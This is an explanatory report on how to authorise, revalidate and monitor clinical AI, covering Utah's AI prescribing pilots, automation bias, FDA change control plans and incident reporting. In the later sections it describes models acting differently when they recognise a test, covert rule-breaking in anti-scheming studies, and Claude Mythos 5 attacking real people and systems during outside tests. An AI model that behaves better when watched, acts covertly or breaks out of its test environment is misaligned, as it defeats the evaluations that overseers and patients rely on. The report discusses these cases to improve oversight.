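Utah has since approved more companies. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, plans to have AI start renewing prescriptions for common depression and anxiety drugs by the end of 2026. Patients must be stable on a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. In September, Nolla Health went further and let an AI write first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans and does not treat severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

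| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs that are not controlled | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Physician checks each case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
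| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Unlike Doctronic's pilot, Legion's has pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the rate of physician agreement with the AI to be above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both have failed the first test.

A pass mark stops a company from deciding afterwards that its results were good enough. But a pass mark of 98% may be higher than the rate at which two physicians agree with each other. If Utah's reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, and that is around 91% of the time, a system could hardly reach 98% on merit. It could reach 98% if reviewers queried fewer cases, and a company that picks its own reviewers would have a reason to prefer lenient ones. A better test might count only disagreements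 that an outside physician considers potentially harmful, and set a low limit on them.

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, describes three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One is Nolla's. The other two, for routine refills and pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by 8 October. Utah has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. It also wants the board to consider, as one long-term model, a "digital residency" that would follow a federal evaluation much as a doctor's supervised years follow medical school.

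### Staged permission elsewhere

The UK's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended in September 2026 that clinical AI should start with an "L-plate", the sign that learner drivers put on their cars. Under this staged authorisation, permission would start narrow and supervised and widen as evidence accumulates. In Britain, an independent examiner, not the driver's instructor, decides when the L-plates come off, a safeguard that phase one in Utah lacked.

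A scale of autonomy levels helps regulators say what they have permitted. JMIR, a publisher of medical informatics journals, carried a five-level scale for AI in November 2026. A scale alone does not settle how many cases a system must handle without problems before it moves up a level, or what should move it back down. Ten Cate's levels also leave these questions to supervisors' judgement.

Google tested a different arrangement, in which the AI does part of the job and never progresses to the rest. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (July 2025), its system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician edited before anything reached the patient. In 60 simulated consultations, Google compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners,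 physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restriction.

The AI took better histories and wrote better summaries than either group of clinicians, and the final decisions were better too. Overseeing it also took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. However, the patients were actors, and the clinicians were not used to interviewing a patient without giving advice. Because a physician is involved in every case, the arrangement does not require proving safety from 250 cases, but its safety depends on physicians still reading the summaries carefully after they have read a thousand of them.

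### Whether skill on one task carries over

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Supervisors make the same inference about trainees when they treat good work on the activities they have watched as a reason to trust a trainee with similar ones.

The inference is weak even for doctors. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found that a physician's performance on one case was a poor predictor of their performance on another. Medical schools responded by testing students on many short cases instead of a few long ones.

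Performance on one task seems to be a less reliable guide to performance on another for models than for clinicians. In the grading study by Buckley and colleagues, Claude graded emergency diagnoses about as well as a physician but did far worse than one on diagnostic reasoning. A supervisor who had seen only the first result would have expected Claude to do much better on the second.

Bean, Payne and colleagues found a similar gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Given written medical scenarios, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public used the same models for the same scenarios, they named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the models. Newer models may do better, but Doctronic's AI also depends on what patients think to tell it.

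So each new activity needs its own supervised phase, even if the model has done well at a similar one. In commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a customer has accepted it, and the new version gets less scrutiny than the first. Utah's agreement gives some protection because Doctronic needs written approval to change its plan. The protection would be stronger if approval also restarted the count of reviewed cases for the new drugs.

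### Supervisors who approve by habit

Staged authorisation relies on supervisors noticing errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists do this. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
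|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong by going along with the machine. A physician who sees "renew" at the top of the screen may be swayed in a similar way, though reading a questionnaire differs from reading an X-ray.

The problem probably gets worse as the AI gets better. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner. A trainee who improves needs less supervision, so a bored supervisor does little harm. But a hospital that keeps a physician to catch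 the AI's rare serious errors relies on the physician most when the physician's attention is likely to be lowest.

Missed errors also weaken the statistics. If reviewers overlook 30% of serious errors, a clean run of 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.7%, instead of 1.2%. The agreement rate also rises when reviewers stop reading, so a pilot will look better if its supervisors are tired.

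Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they watch and recording how many they catch. Utah could similarly add to the reviewers' queue a few invented requests that the AI appears to have wrongly approved, such as one from a patient on apixaban who has started taking ibuprofen. If reviewers caught 19 out of 20, their agreement with the AI on real cases would be some evidence that its decisions were sound. If they caught only 10, the state would have a good reason not to move on to phase two, whatever the agreement rate.

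Reviewers could also make their own decision on some requests before seeing the AI's. This would remove some of the time savings that make the service attractive, so a pilot could do this for perhaps one case in ten, chosen at random, and compare how often physicians refuse a renewal with and without seeing the AI's recommendation first.

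## Revalidation when the practitioner keeps changing

Once supervisors stop checking every case, somebody has to find out later whether the practitioner still deserves their trust. The UK does this for doctors through revalidation, which has four steps.

1. *Collect.* The doctor gathers the six kinds of supporting information, from continuing education to complaints and compliments. The GMC requires it to cover the doctor's whole practice, and a doctor who gives inaccurate information puts their own honesty in question.
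2. *Discuss.* Every year a specially trained doctor, the appraiser, goes through the material with the doctor, and they agree on a plan for the next year.
3. *Recommend.* Usually every five years, the responsible officer, who also hears from the employer, advises the GMC to revalidate the doctor or to defer the decision, or reports that the doctor has not engaged.
4. *Decide.* The GMC checks its own records, including any open investigation, and makes the decision.

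Most doctors sit no exam to revalidate. GMC's *What is revalidation?* mentions an assessment only for doctors who have no responsible officer. It also says that revalidation is not the way to raise concerns about a doctor, and that colleagues should report serious ones at once. The five-year cycle is for changes slow enough to be dealt with at the next revalidation.

### Do doctors decline slowly?

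*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005), which covers 62 evaluations, is the best-known evidence for slow decline. In 32 of the evaluations, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only one evaluation found that they did better on every outcome. All twelve studies of medical knowledge found that it fell with experience. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had disproved.

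Later research is less clear. Of the 63 newer evaluations covered in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), 43% at least partly favoured experienced doctors and 22% favoured inexperienced ones. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found that patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die, while the limited data on non-surgical care suggested the opposite. This may be because surgery depends more on skill, which grows with practice, while general medicine depends more on knowledge, which goes out of date. These studies mostly compare older doctors with younger ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of a doctor's decline from those of having trained in a different decade.

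A model version keeps what it learned in training because its parameters are fixed, but that knowledge goes out of date, as a doctor's does. A doctor who never reads a journal will still hear about a new drug from colleagues, but a model gets this information only if the deployer adds it to the instructions or the retrieved documents, or gives the model a way to look it up.

When the developer replaces a model with a new version, the model can gain years of new knowledge in one day, along with new faults. A doctor's competence probably changes gradually, while a model's stays nearly constant for long periods and then suddenly rises or falls. An annual check could easily fall just before one of these sudden changes.

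### What UK revalidation achieved

The GMC commissioned a research group, UMbRELLA, to evaluate the first cycle. In *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation*, Archer, Cameron and colleagues (2018) analysed records of nearly 281,000 doctors and ran eight surveys with more than 85,000 participants.

UMbRELLA found that revalidation had brought most doctors into the system. By January 2017 the GMC had made about 205,000 decisions about doctors who still held a licence. It revalidated the doctor in 77% of them and deferred for lack of evidence in 22%. In 254 decisions, or about one in 800, it accepted that the doctor had not engaged. None of the three possible recommendations covers a doctor who took part but is not good enough. Those cases go to separate fitness-to-practise proceedings. UMbRELLA found no statistical evidence that revalidation had reduced employers' referrals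 to those proceedings by catching problems earlier.

Only 69.9% of locums, who fill temporary gaps in staffing, had ever had an appraisal, compared with 97.6% of GPs. A second evaluation, *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), found that hospitals did not reliably pass on information when a doctor moved. A rented model is in some ways like a locum who works at hundreds of hospitals at once, each of which sees only its own share of the work.

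In UMbRELLA's survey, 42.4% of doctors said they had changed something after their latest appraisal, according to the GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report*. Most of the changes were to how much continuing education they did or what it covered. Only 16.7% of the doctors invited replied, and those who valued appraisal may have been more likely to do so.

The second evaluation tested whether revalidation affected patient outcomes. Doctors were due for revalidation on different dates, so the researchers could separate its effect from the general improvement in hospital care. They tracked six conditions and operations, including heart attacks, strokes and hip replacements, and found no effect on deaths or readmissions, even among consultants with poor earlier results. But the test was weak because, with one exception, doctors and hospitals together accounted for no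 more than 11% of the variation in outcomes, with the rest due to chance and unrecorded differences between patients. Even a real improvement in doctors' work would barely have changed the death rate.

Revalidation affected who stayed in practice. Consultants awaiting their first recommendation were 2.3 times as likely to stop clinical work in any given period as they had been before the scheme applied to them. The study could not show that those who left were worse doctors, or that the scheme was worth its cost.

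Appraisal may find few bad doctors partly because its two purposes conflict. Doctors talk more frankly about their weaknesses if the conversation is confidential, and some people interviewed for the second evaluation did not want appraisers to use appraisal to look for problems. In general practice, most concerns came from patients' complaints. A hospital checking a model does not face this conflict because it can read the logs without anyone having to admit a weakness, so it can keep the portfolio of evidence and drop the conversation.

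### Recertification in the United States

American specialists hold certificates from private boards. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) stopped issuing lifelong certificates, and doctors who certified from then on had to requalify every ten years. Those who had certified earlier were exempt, so researchers could compare the two groups.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to requalify, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. Hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented rose almost equally in both groups, from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year in the first and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the second. The annual cost of care grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to requalify.

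*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 105 doctors at four veterans' medical centres. It found no significant difference between doctors with the two kinds of certificate on any of ten measures, such as blood pressure control and cancer screening. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

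*Certification status tied to physician performance measures* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes a later study of 1,260 doctors who had all certified in 1991. Those who kept up their certificates scored better on some measures of care than those who let them lapse. Conscientious doctors are probably more likely to requalify, so the link does not show that the requirement improved anyone.

Instead of taking the ten-year exam, doctors can now answer up to 30 questions a quarter from the board and pass or fail after five years. The board's own researchers studied more than 4,000 hospital doctors (ABIM, 2025). Patients of the top quarter of scorers were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. This suggests that the questions measure something that matters to patients. But because the doctors treated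 these patients before taking the test, the study cannot show that answering the questions made anyone a better doctor.

The first of these findings is more useful for models, because nobody expects a model to improve by taking an exam. The exam only has to distinguish a good version from a bad one, and the regulator or hospital has to be willing to fail the bad one. ABIM seldom fails doctors. By its own figures, 98–99% of certificates due meet the assessment requirement each year.

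### What exactly would be revalidated?

A doctor who changes hospitals, learns a new operation or starts using new software is still the same doctor, with the same GMC number. A regulator that gave registration numbers to AI models would have to decide what counts as the same model.

Suppose a 78-year-old man with diabetes goes into hospital and his kidney function drops sharply. The ward doctors stop his metformin, a diabetes drug that is unsafe when the kidneys work that poorly. A good discharge letter tells the GP that they stopped it and why. The hospital's deployed model writes that letter on Monday, and then one thing changes.

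| What changes | Who changes it | What the letter does next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters: a new model version | The developer | The notes say "metformin held". The new version treats this as a short pause and tells the GP to restart the drug. |
| Instructions: "list only medicines the patient is taking now" | The hospital | The letter leaves metformin out, and the GP's repeat prescription carries on. |
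| Tools: the laboratory link now returns only the latest day's results | The laboratory's software supplier | The letter says that metformin has stopped but gives no reason, so the GP restarts it. |
| Retrieved data: a general diabetes guideline replaces one on kidney disease | The hospital | The letter recommends metformin as the usual first choice. |

The product name is the same in every row, so an approval tied to the name would remain valid through all four changes. An approval tied to the parameters would lapse only with the first change. An approval tied to the whole setup in one hospital would lapse with any of the four, but this means it would need renewing every time someone edited a sentence.

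It would also take an enormous amount of work. If a developer released six versions a year and 200 hospitals each used its model for five tasks, a regulator would have to issue 6,000 approvals a year for that developer alone, plus more for any changes the hospitals made themselves. The only practical option is probably to divide the work. A national body could test each version once on common medical tasks, and each hospital could test its own instructions, tools and data. Neither test would be enough alone. For example, the new version in the first row could pass a national test if nobody had written "held" in the test material.

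No fixed revalidation cycle would keep up with the changes to deployed models. In December 2025 Anthropic's newest large model was Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5.2 came later that year. Each annual appraisal would have assessed a different model, and a five-yearly one would have skipped whole generations. The faulty updates to the company's programming assistant in spring 2026 and their reversals amounted to six changes in 47 days.

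### Approval tied to changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ties review to changes in a device rather than to a fixed schedule. Normally a manufacturer needs fresh authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking authorisation again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says that a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

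Take a company that sells software for scoring sepsis risk and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan might read as follows.

1. *Description of modifications.* The company will retrain the model on newer patient records. The inputs and the purpose will stay the same.
2. *Modification protocol.* The company will test the new version on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. The AUC must be at least as high as before, both overall and for patients over 80.
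3. *Impact assessment.* The new version might raise more alerts and tire the nurses, so the company will set a limit on alerts per ward.

The company releases the new version if it passes; otherwise, customers keep the old one. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the plan should include a table matching each change to its tests and should assess the changes both individually and together. The FDA may also require labels that describe what changed and the evidence supporting it.

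A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could affect safety. A change to the device's intended use also needs one, as Healthcare Dive explains, so the sepsis company could not start scoring children or let the software order antibiotics without one. The FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a law firm's commentary on the guidance. A manufacturer therefore cannot ask for permission to improve the product in general.

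One FDA rule guards against gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous edition. Otherwise, a long series of small changes that the FDA had never seen could become the standard for the next product. A hospital's surveillance chart needs an old baseline for the same reason.

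Change control plans suit a sepsis score much better than they suit a general-purpose language model. They apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and a tool that drafts letters may not count as one.

The first difficulty is describing the change. The plan could describe it as "replace version A with version B", but B may differ from A in thousands of ways that even the developer cannot list. The plan could instead specify a fixed set of clinical cases and allow any version that passes them. That seems workable, but such a test finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

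The second is that the company holding the authorisation often does not control the model. A firm that sells letter-writing software may rent the model from a developer whose updates serve millions of other customers. The firm's plan cannot bind the developer, and it may not cover the hospital's edits to the instructions.

The third is more serious, because a change control plan assumes that the manufacturer can refuse a change that fails the test. If the new version fails on 20 May and the developer retires the old one on 1 June, the firm then has no version it can use that has passed the test. A hospital would need a second model that had already passed, or enough staff to write the letters themselves for a while.

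Deciding which changes deserve a retest is also hard. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each letter needs about 67 hours to read 400, and no hospital would spend that long checking one reworded instruction. But small changes can also do harm, as when a two-line word limit made Anthropic's programming assistant worse. The hospital could automatically rerun a fixed set of cases after every change and ask a doctor to read only the letters whose clinical content had changed.

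Scheduled testing would still have some use. If a new guideline comes out and the model stays the same, no software change will trigger a test, although the model's advice may now be wrong. A new guideline should therefore trigger a test too, and a yearly check would catch any guidelines that nobody noticed.

### Does a retest measure ordinary work?

Any retest is useful only if the result reflects the model's everyday performance. When questions leak, doctors' exam results can fail to reflect how they perform in practice. In 2010 the American Board of Internal Medicine sanctioned 139 doctors for seeking or sharing exam questions through a revision course.

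A model can learn leaked questions without anyone intending to cheat, because its training data include much of the public internet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, although the most capable ones showed little sign of a drop. If a model can answer 80% of unseen questions correctly, and it gets every leaked question right, it will score 86% on an exam where 30% of the questions have leaked. It would then pass an exam with a pass mark of 85%, which it would otherwise fail.

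New questions solve that problem, but models can still recognize that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. Both did better on transcripts in which a model had used tools and worked through several steps.

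Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Special training cut these from 13% of test cases to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and models took fewer covert actions when they believed this than when they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

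By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was getting in the way of testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results. In the UK AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly treated real people as part of a simulation.

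For revalidation, the worst effect is on comparisons over time. Suppose a model sometimes cannot open a scanned document and guesses at the contents without saying so. It does this in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 5% of all others. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is

a × 1% + (1 − a) × 5%

A version that recognises half the tests will show a fault rate of 3%, and its successor, which recognises 90% of them, will show 1.4%. The regulator will see the rate fall by more than half, while patients still face a rate of 5%.

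A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters less for plain mistakes than for misconduct. A model that misreads "held" would presumably misread it in a test too, because it does not detect the error. Recognising the test can help only where the model could have done better, for instance by disclosing a guess, rechecking the record or staying within its instructions. A hospital can therefore rely more on retests of the model's medical knowledge than on retests of its honesty.

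People also do better when someone is watching. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without notice, but staff know about a visit once it has begun. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks at 1,984 hospitals with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

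The number of admissions did not change, nor did infection rates or the study's other safety measures. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the lower death rate did not seem to come from anything the inspectors look for, and that the researchers thought staff were more alert. Afterwards the death rate went back up. An inspector who judged a hospital by that week would have thought it slightly safer than it was.

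The adjusted difference is under 2% of the death rate, partly because tired staff can only try so much harder for a week. A model has no similar limit and could in principle behave one way in every test and another way everywhere else. That is why the made-up rates of 1% and 5% are far apart, though nobody has shown a gap that large in clinical work.

### Testing on real cases

If models recognise tests because tests look artificial, a hospital can use real cases. Before accepting a new version, the hospital could take the records of several hundred recent patients, restore each to how it stood when the letter was due, and run them through the software that handles live work. Doctors would then compare the old and new letters without knowing which version wrote which. Recent patients are best because their records are unlikely to have been in the training data.

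Details can still reveal that a case is a test. If the system clock says December 2026 and the newest entry in the notes is from March, the model may infer that nobody is waiting for the letter. The hospital can set the clock back, but then a tool that looks up today's guidelines will return documents dated later than the clock. If a guideline has changed since March, a letter that was right then may also now be wrong, so somebody has to recheck the marking scheme.

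The hospital can avoid most of this by running the new version silently on today's patients, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. The old version still writes the letters that go out, and doctors compare them with the new version's unsent letters. The input is real and current, so nothing in it marks it as a test.

Neither method works well when the model's actions affect what happens next. Doctronic's AI interviews patients before it recommends a renewal. If a new version asks a question that the old one did not, past cases won't contain the patient's answer. A model that books appointments or sends messages would need a simulated hospital, as in case review, and might detect the simulation. For such tasks, the hospital has to let the new version handle a few real patients under close supervision, as it would with a doctor returning after a long absence.

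## Incident reporting and learning from failure

Audits, charts and retests mostly find faults that somebody thought to look for. An incident report can reveal a fault nobody expected, because anyone who notices something wrong can write one. But a report helps patients only if somebody investigates it and somebody with the power to change things acts on the findings.

### From a report to a change in practice

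The best-known reporting system, in American aviation, grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear of it, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

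The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of describing their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an independent third party since 1976. A report goes through five steps.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened.
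2. At least two analysts read the report and identify the hazard, according to the pilots' association AOPA.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can deal with it.
4. Staff match the report with others about the same event and remove everything that identifies the reporter.
5. The report goes into a searchable database, where analysts look for patterns.

NASA (2021) puts the output at roughly 120–160 alerts and notices a year. NASA cannot order anyone to act on them.

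People who report within 10 days get what the FAA calls limited immunity, which covers only minor violations, according to the magazine *Flying*. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation but imposes no fine or suspension. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. About 42% of reports involve no infraction, so immunity cannot be the only reason people write them.

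In the NHS, a nurse who gives a wrong dose records it in the hospital's software, which passes the record to the national system. The hospital decides whether to investigate. A national team looks for risks that other hospitals should know about and can issue an alert with required actions and a deadline. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates a few problems that recur across hospitals in England. By law, it can disclose what staff tell it only in narrow circumstances.

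Some safety researchers argue that healthcare copied aviation's incident database but not its practice of investigating incidents. Airlines use reports, which are short and often unreliable, to prompt inquiries, and they had investigated accidents systematically for decades before they had reporting systems. Hospitals tend to count reports and treat a rising count as a sign of a good safety culture. But repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest that nobody learned from the earlier ones. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents recorded in an earlier NHS system were falls, and nobody learned anything new from most of them.

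The NHS now records 2.5 million events every year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 250 full-time staff, who would have no time left to investigate any.

### How much goes unreported

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared staff reports with patients' notes for a random sample of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Trained nurses screened the notes against 18 criteria, doctors examined those that met at least one, and the researchers checked which incidents staff had reported.

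| | Found by either method | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 324 | 54 (17%) |
| Falls | 52 | 29 (56%) |
| Drug problems | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Unplanned readmissions | 85 | 0 |
| Admissions in which a patient came to harm | 110 | 6 (5%) |

Part of the gap comes from what staff thought they were supposed to report, since not every hospital counts a readmission as an incident. But staff reported only 54 of the 139 incidents that were of types they were always expected to report. These figures come from a single hospital, though it reported more than most.

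Reviewers of the notes missed things too. For those same types of incident, they found 118, and staff had reported 33 of them, or 28%. If staff were equally likely to report the incidents that the reviewers missed, then the 54 reports were also about 28% of the total:

118 × 54 / 33 ≈ 193

That would mean about 50 incidents that neither method found. The true number is probably higher, because a conspicuous incident such as a fall is likely to be found by both methods.

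Changes in the number of reports are therefore hard to interpret. If staff started reporting 34% of incidents instead of 17%, the count would double with no change in safety. A falling count could mean that care has become safer, or that staff have stopped noticing a problem or grown tired of reporting it.

Sari and colleagues list lack of time, lack of feedback and fear of blame or legal action among the reasons staff do not report incidents. *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents* (Stewart, Harrison and Lawton, 2013) also mentions fear of punishment. Aviation uses a neutral recipient and limited immunity to address that fear.

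### Just culture and the Bawa-Garba case

Hospitals cannot promise immunity for everything, because some conduct deserves punishment. Under the usual compromise, known as just culture, staff can report honest errors without punishment, but employers still sanction recklessness. A 2018 NHS guide tells managers to ask in turn whether the person intended harm, was ill, or departed from a clear and workable procedure, and whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same.

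A criminal case showed how easily doctors can lose confidence in such promises. Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician treating him, made serious mistakes. She had just returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure delayed blood results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. The GMC went to court to have her struck off the medical register and won in January 2018, but it lost on appeal that August.

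Trainee doctors must write reflections on their mistakes, and word spread that the prosecution had used one trainee's reflections against her. Her defence organisation said her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. Many doctors nevertheless said they would write less candidly or leave out difficult cases. A government-commissioned review that year recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand such notes from doctors under investigation. The same notes feed into appraisal, so revalidation also suffers when doctors stop writing honestly.

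### Who reports a model's failures?

Reporting systems rely on people noticing that something went wrong. A nurse who gives the wrong drug often realises within minutes. But when a model's discharge letter leaves out that the ward stopped a patient's metformin, the letter looks complete, and neither the GP nor the patient has any reason to doubt it. If the patient falls ill weeks later, the GP will probably attribute the illness to the disease.

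The clinician who signed a letter written by a model has the best chance of noticing an error in it, but reporting the error also means admitting they signed without checking properly. Just culture is therefore still needed when a model does the work, mainly to protect the people who work with it.

It also helps if people who report incidents hear back. In December 2025, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed giving clinicians better feedback on the incidents they report (*Summary minutes*). After the commission published its recommendations in September 2026, HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) called for easy ways for patients and professionals to raise concerns. HSSIB has also begun to investigate hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes.

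Outsiders can look for failures, but much of what they find is of little use. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered prizes for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave awards to nine.

Professional testers are better at reporting incidents. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations in August 2026, more than two months before Anthropic published its own assessment. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and no longer does so by default. A reporting system should lead organisations to describe their own part in a failure and change their practice, as the institute did.

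The developer usually sees the most, but still only part of what happens. At the time of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's automated monitoring covered roughly half of the text from its AI agents, and about 50 runs a week reached a human reviewer. The developer also has the most to lose from a damaging report. After Claude models broke into real systems during an outside partner's tests, Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet, but it doesn't settle whether they should have realised where they were and stopped.

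An outside request also led Anthropic to find a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The company came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The request was enough to make Anthropic look again, so METR did not have to find the incident itself.

### Legal duties to report

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents, or soon will.

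| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure | Little practical effect yet, because the EU agreed to postpone its main high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
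| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most compute-intensive models | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | In force for decades |

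The EU also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

A serious bleed caused by a model's letter, as in the ibuprofen example, may not trigger any of the four duties in the table. One injured patient is far below what California and New York mean by catastrophic harm, and no developer has lost control of a model. The device rules may not cover a tool that drafts letters. If the tool is a device, the EU deals with the injury mainly under its device law, and Article 73 adds a duty only for breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool is not a device, it may not count as high-risk either. Hospital staff can still report the bleed in the NHS system if they work out that the letter caused it.

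The incidents with Mythos 5 probably did not meet California's definition either. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt, and the definition covers deception only when a model uses it against its own developer's controls. The definition has no real equivalent of aviation's near miss, an event that hurt nobody but could if it happened again. Reports of near misses are the most useful to collect, because they show a fault before it does harm. US device makers already have to report some near misses, because a dangerous malfunction counts even if no patient was present.

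California lets members of the public report critical incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, but the developer may have replaced the model involved several times before the summary appears.

### What the public does not see

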